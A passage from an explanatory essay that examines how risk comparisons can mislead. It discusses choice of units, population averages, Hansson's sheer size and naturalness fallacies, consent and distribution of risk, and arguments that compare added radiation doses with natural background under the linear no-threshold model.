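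A safety agency that counts deaths would give equal credit for preventing ten fatal falls and ten drownings. If it counted years of life lost, it would give about twice as much credit for preventing the drownings. Fischhoff notes that using loss of life expectancy places particular value on the lives of young people. One possible defense is that everyone dies eventually, so safety measures can only prolong life. But an old person may have just as strong a claim to protection as a child. Death rates can't resolve that disagreement, and an analyst who picks either unit takes a position on it, perhaps without noticing.

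Both units also leave out people who are harmed but survive. Fischhoff observes that measuring only one kind of harm favours technologies that cause several kinds, because most of their damage goes uncounted.

### Averages over people who run no risk

In 1980, according to MSHA, 133 of 253,007 coal miners died in accidents, or 526 per million. The United States had about 227 million people, so the average American's risk of dying in a coal mining accident was 0.6 per million. A table of national averages would therefore put coal mining beside lightning, which CMA lists at 0.5. But a miner's risk from the job was about a thousand times the average American's risk from lightning, and two and a half times the average American's risk from motor vehicles.

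A population average is the risk to exposed people multiplied by their share of the population, here about one in 900. A hazard can therefore look negligible because it is mild or because very few people are exposed to it, and the average doesn't distinguish the two. *A Comparison of Risk*, a US government table of accidental deaths in 1999–2003, divides deaths by the whole population of about 285 million, including people who never fly, though its notes recommend also looking at deaths per passenger mile when comparing forms of transport.

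The same thing can happen in a single town. In Evanston, the invented town with the chemical plant, the risk is two in a million for each resident only if all 3,500 share it equally. Suppose instead that half the risk fell on 35 people living by the fence, who are also the residents most likely to come to the meeting. Each would face a risk of 100 in a million, fifty times the average, and the manager's statement about the average resident would still be correct.

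Averages over a whole population are useful for some purposes. A health department setting a national budget needs to know how many people a hazard kills in total. But when a company uses an average to tell particular people that their risk is small, it needs to show that their risk is close to the average.

### Converting between periods

Some tables give the chance of death in a year and others the chance over a lifetime. Comparing a yearly figure for one hazard with a lifetime figure for another can make the first look some 70 times smaller than it should. To put them on the same footing, let *P* be the probability that an event happens at least once in *T* years, and *h* the constant yearly probability that would produce it. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*, so the chance of getting through all *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. This has to equal 1 − *P*, which gives:

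*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

If a house has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, its chance of staying dry throughout is 0.74. Since 0.74^(1/30) is about 0.990, the yearly chance of a flood is 1%. Dividing 26% by 30 gives 0.87%, which is too low because some houses flood more than once and the 26% counts them only once. The error hardly matters for small probabilities. For example, Wilson and Crouch's rate of 240 road deaths per million people a year builds up to a 1.76% chance of dying on the road over 74 years, and dividing this by 74 gives 238 per million.

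The formula gives a constant yearly risk even when the real risk varies from year to year. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new bridge has a flaw that will bring it down under its first full load, and that otherwise it will stand for 50 years. Converted over 50 years, this is a yearly risk of 0.21%, which might compare well with other structures. But the people on the bridge during the first full load face a 10% risk, and everyone after them faces none. The converted figure would also suggest that nearly all the danger still lies ahead after the first year, when it is actually over.

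A constant rate fits hazards that recur under roughly stable conditions, such as floods and road accidents, but it fits badly where the danger comes at one moment, as in an operation, or where survival shows that a suspected flaw was never there. The danger of flying is also concentrated, though less sharply. *Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) reproduces Boeing's figures for a typical flight of an hour and a half. Takeoff and landing take up 2% of the time and account for 30% of fatal accidents, while cruising takes up 57% of the time and accounts for 11%. Takeoff and landing are therefore nearly 80 times as dangerous per minute as cruising, so an average hourly rate doesn't describe any part of the flight well.

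### Four kinds of number

Two figures in the same unit may rest on different kinds of evidence. The rate for car deaths is an observed frequency, the number of deaths counted divided by the miles driven. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure of one meltdown in 20,000 plant-years is a model estimate, which analysts calculated from assumptions about how reactors fail. The state agency's 0.007 cancers in Evanston is an upper bound, because the agency chose pessimistic assumptions so that the true figure would probably be lower. The engineers' 10% for the bridge is a personal judgment if they based it on experience or general reasoning, without a calculation.

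Counting is the most reliable of these methods when there are many events to count, but it can mislead when events are rare. A year without airline deaths does not mean that flying has no risk, as the Embry-Riddle study's lead author said in an AviationPros article. A standard rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). The Union of Concerned Scientists expected one meltdown in 2,000 plant-years. To rule out that rate by experience alone, the industry would have needed about 6,000 plant-years without a meltdown.

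Readers of a table that mixes these kinds of number may rank them as if they were equally firm. Upper bounds support conclusions in only one direction. If the upper bound for a plant is below the counted risk of driving, the plant is very probably safer than driving, but if it is above, the plant could be either safer or more dangerous. Regulators who rank hazards by upper bounds may put the least understood hazard at the top, because uncertainty raises its upper bound.

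Unstudied hazards cause the opposite problem. An unstudied chemical may be missing from the table, and readers can easily mistake its absence for zero risk. Laird argues that risk assessment tends to recognise a hazard only when there is evidence of harm, which leaves the burden of proof on the people exposed to it.

Personal judgments are the hardest to place in a ranking. Two competent people can give very different figures without either making an arithmetical mistake, and one outcome rarely shows who was right. Comparing such a figure with a death rate can help convey what the person means by it, but it doesn't make the judgment better supported.

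Mixed tables can still be useful. CMA accepts that a slightly inaccurate estimate can serve when risks differ by factors of 10, 100 or more. But the difference between the risks has to be larger than the combined uncertainty, and estimates for reactor accidents differed by a factor of 100.

### Questions to ask about a unit

Someone presented with a risk comparison can ask:

- What does it count, and which harms does that leave out?
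- What does it divide by, and does the danger really grow in proportion to that?
- Who is in the average, and how different is the risk for the people who have to bear it?
- Do both figures cover the same period, and is the danger one that recurs?
- Is each figure a count, a model estimate, an upper bound or a judgment?
- Who chose the unit, and what were they trying to show?
- Would another reasonable unit reverse the order?

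A comparison shouldn't be rejected only because whoever chose the unit had an interest in the result. Embry-Riddle's aviation safety center receives money from Boeing, for example, but US airlines are safer than cars per mile, per journey and per hour, so choosing another of these units would not have changed the ranking. For coal mining, the unit does change the ranking. Between 1950 and 1970 mining became safer per ton of coal but more dangerous per miner, so anyone who says it became safer has to explain why the rate per ton matters more.

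## Does accepting one risk commit anyone to accepting a smaller one?

If the manager of the Evanston plant has chosen a fair unit and the emissions are less dangerous than driving, premise 2 of the acceptability argument is true. The argument also depends on premise 1, that people accept the risk of driving, and premise 3, that anyone who accepts one risk should accept any smaller one. Premise 1 is true only in a limited sense. Premise 3 is false, although a few similar but narrower principles are much harder to reject.

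### Do people accept the risks they run?

People run many risks that they have never accepted in any ordinary sense. Someone who eats peanut butter every day runs a small risk of liver cancer from aflatoxin, but may never have heard of aflatoxin. Someone who lives twenty miles from work and nowhere near a bus route knows that driving is dangerous, but would have to give up the job to avoid it. Even people who freely choose to drive do so to get somewhere, and nearly all of them would avoid the risk if they could make the same trip at the same price without it.

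The best-known attempt to infer acceptance from behaviour is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the American engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr held that society had found, through trial, error and correction, acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. If so, accident records reveal what people accept. He plotted the risk of death from various activities against estimates of their benefits, and concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. On that ratio, a manager who compared the plant's emissions with skiing would have to show that the emissions were about a thousand times less dangerous, because the neighbours didn't choose them.

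The ratio is doubtful. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (J. J. Cohen, not Bernard Cohen) reanalysed Starr's data in 1975. Starr's curve for involuntary risks rested on four points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to plot. When Otway and Cohen left that point out and fitted new curves, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed, so no single ratio separates them. The other points were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another defensible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that people cared a good deal about whether they could control or avoid a risk. They also noted that Starr had attached caveats to the results, which later writers often left out.

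Driving is the standard example of a risk that people accept, but in the best-known study of what people accept, it was one of the four activities on the curve for involuntary risks, which people don't choose.

Starr also observed that more people travelled by car as cars became safer, and thought that the level at which the risk settled probably represented a true judgment by society. Otway and Cohen point out that disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation while participation grew about sevenfold, so people may simply have become able to afford cars. *Note on Starr's analysis*, from the papers of the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, raises the question of whether people know the risks they take and perceive them rationally. It also mentions the thrill of danger. Some of the risk in hang-gliding may be enjoyable to the pilot, unlike the risk from ethylene oxide.

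The process of trial, error and correction is also still going on. US coal mining has become so much safer that a company using a miner's risk as its benchmark could have defended a risk fourteen times as large in 1970 as in 2025. But it would be strange to say that Americans accepted the 1970 rate, since Congress had passed a mine safety act in December 1969 to bring it down. Governments also try to make driving safer by paying for crash barriers and requiring airbags. Premise 1 is therefore true at most in the sense that people put up with the danger of driving because they need to travel, while trying to reduce it.

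### The sheer size fallacy

Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, lists ten mistakes that are common in public debates about risk. The first is the acceptability argument, which Hansson calls the sheer size fallacy. Curry (2013), in *Fallacies of risk*, a blog post with the same title, reprints Hansson's wording:

> X is accepted.
> Y is a smaller risk than X.
> Y should be accepted.

In one of Hansson's examples, someone defends a technology by saying that its risks are smaller than the risk of a meteorite landing on your head. Hansson objects that nobody has a choice between the technology and the meteorite. Meteorites will fall at the same rate whatever anyone decides about the technology. A comparison can directly guide a decision only if it is between the available options. Someone deciding whether to allow a pesticide should therefore compare it with other pesticides and with ways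 of growing the crop without any.

The second item on the list, the converse sheer size fallacy, is the argument that people who refuse one risk must also refuse any larger one. Suppose parents refuse to buy a toy because its paint carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing their child. A general anaesthetic carries about ten times that risk. By this argument, the parents should also refuse the anaesthetic, even if the child needs an operation to live. But they can easily do without the toy, so even a very small risk is enough reason not to buy it.

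The third is the fallacy of naturalness, which means judging whether something is acceptable by whether it is natural. Aflatoxin is natural, but food regulators still limit it. The argument from natural background levels depends on a similar mistake. If a river floods a town about once every thirty years, and a dam operator upstream also floods it once a century by releasing water to save money, the operator can't defend this by pointing out that the river floods the town more often. The residents live with the natural floods because they can't stop them, but they could stop the operator.

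Premise 3 is partly true. If a resident of Evanston says that nobody should ever have to face a risk as large as two in a million, the manager can fairly ask why the resident drives. The comparison shows that the size of the risk can't be the whole objection, but the resident may have other objections that the manager still has to answer.

### Choosing among options

The idea that acceptability depends on the alternatives is older than Hansson's list. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued for it in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that they developed into a book, *Acceptable Risk* (1981). In their view, people accept options, not risks. Each option has risks, costs and benefits, and a person may accept a dangerous one because the others are worse. No single number can therefore express how much risk a society finds acceptable.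 If a safer option becomes available, a risk that was acceptable last year may no longer be acceptable, even though its size hasn't changed.

For example, farmers in a hypothetical region of one million people can protect a crop with either of two pesticides that cost the same.

| Option | Expected deaths a year | Value of the crop saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide A | 10 | $50 million |
| Pesticide B | 1 | $50 million |
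| No pesticide | 0 | $0 |

At Wilson and Crouch's rate, motor vehicles would kill 240 people a year in this region. Pesticide A is 24 times less dangerous, so by the acceptability argument the region should accept it. But choosing A instead of B would kill nine more people a year, on average, with no benefit to anyone. The region should refuse A, even if it is right to accept the much larger risk of driving.

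The number of road deaths doesn't affect the choice between A and B. B would still be better if cars killed 24 people a year, or 2,400. Choosing between B and no pesticide is harder, because the region has to weigh $50 million against one expected death, but counting road deaths doesn't help there either. If B cost $45 million a year more than A, the region would be paying $5 million for each death avoided. It would then have to decide whether that was too much, and A might be the better choice.

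The decision therefore depends heavily on who lists the options. Fischhoff and colleagues found that how people define the problem, including which options they consider, controls many of these decisions. The manufacturer of A would probably like the region to choose between A and nothing. Comparing A with driving helps the manufacturer for the same reason, because people can debate at length whether A is safer than a car without mentioning B.

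### Who chooses the risk, and who gains from it

Two options can also have the same expected deaths and the same total benefit and still differ in ways that matter. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) describes many policy disputes as clashes between "risk" as a noun and "to risk" as a verb. Experts tend to ask how large a risk is, while the public often objects to someone risking other people's lives. Such objections are separate, though people tend to call them all complaints about "involuntary" risk, and a company may be able to answer one without answering the rest.

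A risk is voluntary if people could have avoided it without undue hardship. Suppose a rock climber and a neighbour of a chemical plant each run a risk of 100 in a million a year. The climber could stop at any time, so continuing to climb is good evidence that the climber finds it worth the danger. The neighbour would have to sell the house and perhaps change jobs, so staying shows only that moving would be worse. A manager who tells the neighbour that plenty of people go climbing is wrongly treating the two choices as the same kind of evidence.

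Consent requires the people who create a risk to ask first. Medical researchers have to tell their subjects about the possible dangers, and about what nobody yet knows, and get their agreement. If a doctor secretly gave a patient an experimental drug, it would be a poor excuse to say that the drug was safer than the patient's drive to the hospital. The patient might well have agreed, but the doctor had no right to make that decision. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, asks why new technologies should be any different, since their makers are often just as unsure of the effects. One answer is that a chemical plant can't get a signature from everyone downwind, and if a single refusal could stop it, hardly anyone could build anything. Planning hearings and elections are also ways of asking, though the consent they give is weaker.

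Having control over a risk is different from choosing it. Sagoff, in *On Markets for Risk*, describes the warnings painted in huge red letters inside the buses of Washington, D.C. An outsider might conclude from them that people feared traffic accidents more than anything else, yet the same people didn't bother with seat belts in their own cars. Bus passengers choose to ride, so a lack of choice doesn't explain the difference. One explanation is that they can't brake or slow down if the driver is reckless. Control can be a good reason to treat two risks differently, because a careful, sober driver may face much less danger than the average figure suggests. But it is probably the weakest of these objections, since many drivers overestimate how much their skill protects them, and skill helps little against an oncoming drunk driver.

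Arguably the strongest objection concerns who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic benefit to the country may be greater than the total harm to health, but the neighbours bear all of that harm and receive only a small share of the benefit. An analyst who adds up everyone's gains and losses would still approve the factory. Hansson finds it odd that in mainstream economics one person's gain can't outweigh another's loss unless both agree, while risk analysts routinely allow this. The same problem arises in Evanston, where 3,500 people breathe emissions of the gas that hospitals all over the country use to sterilise instruments. When those people drive, by contrast, they get the benefit of the trip themselves.

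Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives an even simpler case, in which it matters whether a person earns a fortune by endangering themselves or somebody else. The two risks can have the same expected number of deaths without being equally acceptable. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, connects this with deontological ethics, moral theories concerned with how people should treat one another rather than with producing the best total outcome. On such a view, the basic question is on what terms some people may impose a risk on others. According to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, analysts often leave out fairness and rights when they first define a problem, which later leads to disputes about their results.

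Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, meaning that the right holds unless there is a strong enough reason to override it. Barring exceptional cases, Hansson would let only the person's own interest override it. This is a demanding rule, since anyone who drives to the shops puts pedestrians at risk. It may still allow driving if the pedestrians also gain from living in a place where people can drive, because they drive themselves or rely on deliveries and ambulances. Some residents of Evanston will need surgery one day, so they gain a little from the gas, but it is hard to say whether they gain enough to override their right.

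A company might answer the objections about consent and distribution together by offering its neighbours money to bear the risk, provided they took it. Viscusi and Gayer argue in *Safety at Any Price* that workers who know a job is dangerous receive considerably higher pay for it. In a well-functioning market, the extra pay would be enough to make them willing to bear the risk. But wages are an unreliable guide to how much money is enough. Otway and Cohen found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller mines had higher accident rates. Manuals on setting industrial wages attributed at most a tenth of pay to the hazards of the job.

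### Many small risks

Suppose companies propose a thousand new activities, each of which would add a one-in-a-million chance of death per year for everyone in a country. Each would be 240 times less dangerous than motor vehicles were on Wilson and Crouch's figures, so by the acceptability argument, people should accept each one. The total risk would be about 1,000 in a million a year, more than four times the risk from motor vehicles. Over 74 years, each person would have about a 7% chance of dying from one of these activities, compared with 1.8% from motor vehicles, and average life expectancy would fall by about 2.7 years.

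Comparing each new risk separately with the same benchmark ignores how the risks add up. A household that bought anything that cost less than its monthly rent would soon have no money for the rent, although every purchase would pass the test. A sensible household keeps a running total, which for risks would mean adding the new risk to those people already bear and then asking whether the addition is worth accepting.

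A similar problem arises when one hazard recurs, because a risk that looks trivial each time can add up to one that deserves attention. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a plurality of the US Supreme Court wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. The justices meant this as an illustration, not an estimate. But at that risk per glass, someone who drank eight glasses a day for 70 years would drink about 204,000 glasses and face a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying of cancer from the water. If all 227 million Americans drank that much, the water would kill about 660 people a year.

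Accumulation is a serious problem for any rule that approves risks by size alone. But the benefits of the thousand activities add up too, so accumulation is not a reason to refuse them all. If each activity were worth its risk to the people who bore it, given the risks they already bore, those people would be better off with all thousand, even though their lives would be shorter. The case for accepting them all would be weaker if most of the activities were like pesticide A, with a safer substitute that nobody had looked for.

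### Replies from defenders of comparisons

The best defense of risk comparisons is that a society that ignores the relative size of risks will waste money that could have saved lives. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, reports that formal risk assessment can often identify ways to reduce risk more with the same resources, and that people therefore call some current practices irrational. Viscusi and Gayer go further, arguing that agencies that put no limit on safety spending frequently sacrifice lives. Money spent on a tiny risk is not available for a larger one, and the families who pay for it through prices and taxes have less to spend on their own health.

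For example, suppose a scrubber would remove all the Evanston plant's emissions for $1 million. On the state's worst-case estimate, it would prevent 0.007 cancers over 70 years, at about $140 million per cancer. Suppose also that a programme to help people stop smoking could prevent ten cancers for the same $1 million. (Both costs are invented.) Anyone who could spend the money on either would need a very good reason to buy the scrubber.

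Hansson considers it a myth that every sector of society should apply the same standards to reducing risk. Traffic safety is tied to town planning, and workplace safety to labour law, so a single calculation for all of them would miss much of what voters and their representatives care about. That is a fair reason not to decide by calculation alone, but a weak one for ignoring a difference of more than a thousandfold in what the same money could do.

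The consistency reply holds, but it supports less than companies usually want. It applies when somebody has a budget and can spend it on reducing either risk, because the two risks are then alternatives in one decision, as Hansson requires. But if the company doesn't buy the scrubber, the million dollars will probably go to its shareholders, not to helping people stop smoking. The company could instead offer to pay for a smoking programme in Evanston. That offer would be a far better argument than a comparison with driving, because the neighbours themselves would gain, and they would be much safer than the scrubber could make them.

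Another reply appeals to de minimis risk, the idea that some risks are too small to deserve regulation or attention. People have applied it to traces of chemicals and to trivial doses of radiation. Some such threshold is necessary in practice, because nobody can investigate every risk, and time spent on a small one could go to a bigger one. If the threshold is low enough, even many risks below it add up to a fairly small total. A thousand hazards that each carry a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of death add up to one in a thousand, which is about one-eighteenth of the lifetime risk of death from motor vehicles.

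But a de minimis level doesn't justify accepting a risk just because it is smaller than one people already accept. A lifetime risk of one in a million is close to nothing, but the lifetime risk from motor vehicles is about 18,000 times larger, so a risk can be much smaller than that of driving without being anywhere near negligible. Regulators also have to specify whose risk the level limits. Econlib quotes John Graham of Harvard, who complained that nobody had seriously meant the one-in-a-million standard to apply to a hypothetical "maximally exposed" person. Regulators imagined this person living within two hundred meters of a plant for seventy years and spending all day outdoors. Graham had a point, since such a person is unlikely, but a limit on the average risk could leave people who do live near the plant with a much higher one. Even a negligible risk is worth avoiding if avoiding it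 is free. A de minimis level is a reasonable rule for deciding which risks to investigate, but once someone knows that pesticide B is safer than A and costs the same, there is no reason to keep using A.

The last reply is that critics who talk about consent and fairness are making excuses for irrational fear, since almost any fear can be redescribed as a concern about fairness. This is sometimes true, and risk comparisons can help show when it is. A parent may want to close a school because they believe its asbestos will probably kill the pupils, as some jurors in a mock trial might have supposed. If the risk is 0.23 in a million, the parent is factually mistaken, and respect for their values is no reason to leave the mistake uncorrected.

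Asking what would follow if a stated reason no longer applied helps show whether it is the real one. If neighbours say they object because others get all the benefit, a lower tax bill or a free clinic ought to make some difference to them. If they say they object because nobody asked them, they ought to object to other risks imposed without asking, at least when those are larger and as easy to prevent. Neighbours who fail both tests may simply be frightened of the plant. But they may also have good reason to doubt the company's figures, and even correct figures wouldn't qualify the company to decide whether other people should bear the risk. So the accusation that a stated reason isn't the real one is worth making against particular people when there is evidence for it, but it fails as a general answer to objections about consent and distribution.

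### When a comparison does support acceptance

A familiar risk gives people a good reason to accept a new and smaller one when all of these conditions hold:

- They knew about the familiar risk, could have avoided it, and still think it was worth taking.
- The new activity gives them at least as much benefit as the familiar one.
- They have no better option, such as one with the same benefit and less risk at a similar cost.
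- They have as much say over the new risk, and as much control over it, as they had over the familiar one.
- The new risk is still worth taking when they add it to the risks they already bear.

Ordinary life sometimes meets these strict conditions. Suppose a patient had a knee operation last year, knowing that the anaesthetic carried a risk of about ten in a million, and is glad to have had it. The other knee now hurts just as much. The surgeon can relieve the pain with a newer procedure that carries half the risk, and nothing safer would work. If the patient refuses it as too dangerous, the surgeon can reasonably point to last year's decision. The patient then needs a good reason for deciding differently, and might have one, such as a new heart condition or a baby at home.

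The plant manager's remark about driving meets almost none of these conditions. The neighbours get little benefit from the emissions, nobody asked whether they would accept the risk, and the manager hasn't mentioned whether a scrubber would remove it.

The conditions can be looser when the new risk would replace the old one instead of adding to it. If the company wanted to close an old plant in Evanston and open a cleaner one on the same site, the neighbours would have a reason to prefer the new plant even if they had never accepted the old one. They might still be better off asking for a scrubber on the new plant.

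## Natural background radiation as a benchmark

Natural radiation is a convenient benchmark because nobody has to show that people accept it. Nuclear companies and governments often use it, and in May 2025 it became part of the official case for rewriting US radiation rules. Calling a dose acceptable merely because it is similar to a natural dose is what Hansson calls the fallacy of naturalness. Some arguments from background radiation are better, but they all depend on how the harm from radiation increases with dose.

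### The dose from nature

Analysts calculate a dose in sieverts from the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue (one joule per kilogram is a gray). They multiply this by a factor for the kind of radiation, which is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 20 for the alpha particles that radon gives off. Then they weight each organ by how easily radiation causes cancer there. This puts radon in the lungs and cosmic rays through the whole body on the same scale of expected harm. A sievert is a very large dose, so everyday doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv) or microsieverts. American regulators use the rem, and 100 millirem make 1 mSv.

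UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, used to estimate the world average dose from natural sources at 2.4 mSv a year, the figure people quoted after the Fukushima accident. Its latest estimate is about 3.0 mSv. *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), from Australia's radiation agency, ARPANSA, attributes the increase to more data and better methods, not to more radiation.

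The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) puts the average natural background dose in the United States at 3.1 mSv a year. About 2.3 mSv of this comes from radon and thoron, radioactive gases that seep from the ground and collect indoors. Cosmic rays add 0.3, radioactive potassium and other elements inside the body another 0.3, and rock and soil 0.2. Cohen's 1982 figure of 100 millirem (1 mSv) is a third of the NCRP's total but close to the 0.8 mSv that remains without radon and thoron.

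The natural background dose varies widely from place to place. ARPANSA puts the Australian average at 1.7 mSv a year, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*, a news report on a survey of the evidence, puts the British average at 2.3 mSv. Coloradans receive at least 0.5 mSv a year more than the average American, according to Cohen. Radon levels can differ tenfold between houses on the same street. In parts of Kerala, India, thorium in the beach sand gives some residents more than 10 mSv a year.

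### Three arguments from background

People often run together three arguments:

- The activity adds less than natural background, so it is acceptable.
- It adds less than the differences in background that people ignore when they move house, so it is acceptable.
- It adds only a small percentage of background, so it is trivial.

These arguments would permit very different doses. If being below background were enough, a plant could expose its neighbours to 2.9 mSv a year. That would nearly double their natural dose and be almost three times the American limit for members of the public, 1 mSv a year. The argument from moving house might permit 0.5 mSv, the extra dose in Colorado, or 1.4 mSv, the extra dose an average Australian would get by moving to the United States. If "a small percentage" of background means 1%, the limit would be 0.03 mSv.

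Only the argument from moving house is based on what people do. Hardly anyone asks about cosmic rays before taking a job in Denver, which is some evidence that the extra dose matters little to them. But many of them don't know about it, and those who do are weighing it against a job and a view of the mountains. Their choice suggests that avoiding 0.5 mSv a year isn't worth turning down a job, but they might still want a nuclear plant to spend a few dollars per neighbour to avoid the same dose.

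### The arithmetic of the linear model

Under the linear no-threshold model, a dose *D* carries a risk of *αD*, where *α* is the risk per sievert. Suppose someone receives a background dose *b* and a plant adds *d*. The risk due to the plant is then:

*α*(*b* + *d*) − *αb* = *αd*

If the model is right, the harm from an added dose does not depend on the background dose. A given addition does the same harm in Australia as in Colorado, whether it is larger or smaller than the background dose there.

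The NRC takes *α* for fatal cancer to be 5 in 10,000 per rem, or 5% per sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, kept this round figure in 2007. Cohen's one in 8 million per millirem is 1.25% per sievert, so the standard estimate is now four times as high. At the current estimate, about two weeks in Denver would carry the one-in-a-million risk that Wilson assigned to two months there.

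| Dose received every year | Risk from one year's dose, per million | Risk from 70 years, per million |
|---|---|---|
| World average background, 3.0 mSv | 150 | 10,500 |
| US limit for the public, 1 mSv | 50 | 3,500 |
| 10 microsieverts | 0.5 | 35 |

These risks are nominal, meaning that they are calculated from a model rather than counted. The model implies that natural background radiation gives about one person in a hundred a fatal cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once put the maximum lifetime risk at about the same level. The yearly risk of 150 in a million is more than half the 240 in a million that Wilson and Crouch gave for American motor vehicles.

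Anyone who accepts the linear model should not be reassured that a risk is "below background". In the invented town of Evanston, the worst-case risk from the plant's emissions was two in a million over 70 years. If the only test were whether that risk was lower than the risk from background radiation, the plant could multiply its emissions by 5,000 and still pass.

Applied to 340 million Americans, the model implies that natural radiation causes about 53,000 deaths a year. The figure isn't absurd, though some defenders of nuclear power treat it as a reason to reject the model. The ICRP does advise against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses over huge populations, because the uncertainty is too great. But there is fairly direct evidence that radon, the largest part of natural background, is harmful. The EPA attributes about 21,000 American lung cancer deaths a year to radon, mostly among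 smokers. That estimate starts from studies of uranium miners, but researchers have also compared radon levels in the homes of lung cancer patients with those in other people's homes. When Darby and colleagues pooled 13 such European studies in 2005, they found that the risk of lung cancer rose by about 16% for every 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre, with no sign of a safe level. Ordinary houses often contain that much radon.

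### From a small percentage to ten microsieverts

Regulators can't license every smoke detector and luminous watch the way they license reactors, so they need a dose below which they don't regulate a source. The most influential such level is 10 microsieverts a year, from Safety Series 89, a guide that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 1988 with the Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD.

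Its drafters derived a trivial dose in two ways. First, they judged that people ignore a yearly risk of death between one in ten million and one in a million. With a rounded risk factor of 1% per sievert, that corresponds to 10 to 100 microsieverts a year. Second, they took natural background to be about 2 mSv a year and calculated that one to a few percent of it is 20 to 100 microsieverts, well within the variation that people ignore. Since the same person might receive doses from several exempt sources, they allowed each practice only about 10 microsieverts a year. They also wanted each year of an exempt practice to add less than about one sievert to the total dose across everyone exposed, unless an assessment showed that exemption was the best option anyway.

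At 5% per sievert, the 10-microsievert level carries a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million, which is still within the range the drafters called trivial. The limit on the total dose addresses much of the problem of many small risks adding up. If every American received 10 microsieverts a year from one product, the model would predict 170 deaths a year, but the total dose would be 3,400 sieverts, which is 3,400 times the limit for automatic exemption.

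A level of 10 microsieverts is reasonable because of the small absolute risk and the cost of regulating sources that can do so little harm. Expressing the dose as a percentage of background adds very little to this case. If the world average were 20 mSv, 1% of it would be 200 microsieverts, and the risk from that dose would be ten in a million a year instead of one, although the percentage would be just as small.

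The NRC tried something similar in 1990 with a policy called "below regulatory concern". It would have let the agency exempt practices that exposed individuals to up to 10 millirem (100 microsieverts) a year, or 1 millirem if the practice was widespread, as with consumer products. At today's risk factor, the higher level means five deaths per million people a year. Opponents objected that radioactive waste could end up untracked in ordinary landfills. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991, and Congress revoked it in 1992, along with an earlier version from 1986. NIRS, which campaigns against nuclear power, sees the changes that began in 2025 as an attempt to revive those policies.

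The numbers in the 1990 policy were arguably defensible. But the people living near a landfill would have received the dose while the waste producers saved money, and comparing the dose with background radiation does not address that objection.

### What a threshold would change

If doses below some threshold did no harm, background would matter, though not in the way the arguments above suggest. Suppose, purely for illustration, that radiation were harmless up to a total of 4 mSv a year. A plant that added 2 mSv a year would be harmless in Australia, where it would bring the total to 3.7 mSv. In the United States it would bring the total to 5.1 mSv and could cause cancer, even though the added dose would be smaller than the background there. The right comparison would be between the added dose and the difference between the threshold and the dose people already receive from all other sources.

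The effects of small doses are so small that it is hard to tell whether there is a threshold. AuntMinnieEurope gives an example from the Oxford survey. If 100 people each received 100 mSv in a short time, about one of them would develop cancer because of it, and 42 would develop cancer for other reasons. A Briton takes more than 40 years to receive that much from natural background radiation. Colorado's cancer death rate, which is lower than that of the United States as a whole, does not prove that background radiation is harmless, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The linear model predicts that 0.5 mSv a year for 70 years would raise the lifetime risk of fatal cancer by less than 0.2 percentage points, from about 20%. Coloradans also smoke less than other Americans and fewer of them are obese, which could easily hide a difference of that size.

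Studies of nuclear workers provide better evidence because employers recorded their doses. The largest, INWORKS, covers about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2023 that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. At a typical total of 20 milligrays, the increase would be about 1%. When the researchers excluded everyone above 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per gray roughly doubled but became less certain. This is evidence against a threshold near 100 milligrays, but it provides little information about doses of a few millisieverts. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that results so far from the Million Person Study, another large project covering American workers and veterans, also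 support a linear relationship for some cancers.

The results from places with high natural background point weakly the other way. Nair and colleagues followed about 70,000 people in Kerala and in 2009 reported 1,379 cancers. The cancer rate fell by 13% per gray, with a 95% interval from a fall of 58% to a rise of 46%. The average resident had accumulated about 160 milligrays, so if the INWORKS slope applied, radiation would account for very roughly 100 of the cancers. A modest difference in tobacco use or diagnosis could hide that many. The study makes a much steeper slope unlikely but is compatible with both no effect and an effect slightly below the INWORKS estimate.

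In a 2026 review, the NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold. It repeated its staff's argument that a threshold could exist only if cells repaired all the damage from small doses, or if a single track of radiation could never start a cancer. It also cited the conclusion of a 2020 analysis that any threshold was probably no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). If that means a lifetime total, the average American passes it by the age of four from background radiation alone, and the average Australian by the age of six, so every later dose would add to the risk.

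### Adding to background, and avoiding it

A plant's radiation dose adds to the natural dose. Someone who already faces a 1-in-100 risk from background radiation has no reason to welcome an additional 1-in-300 risk from a plant at the legal limit.

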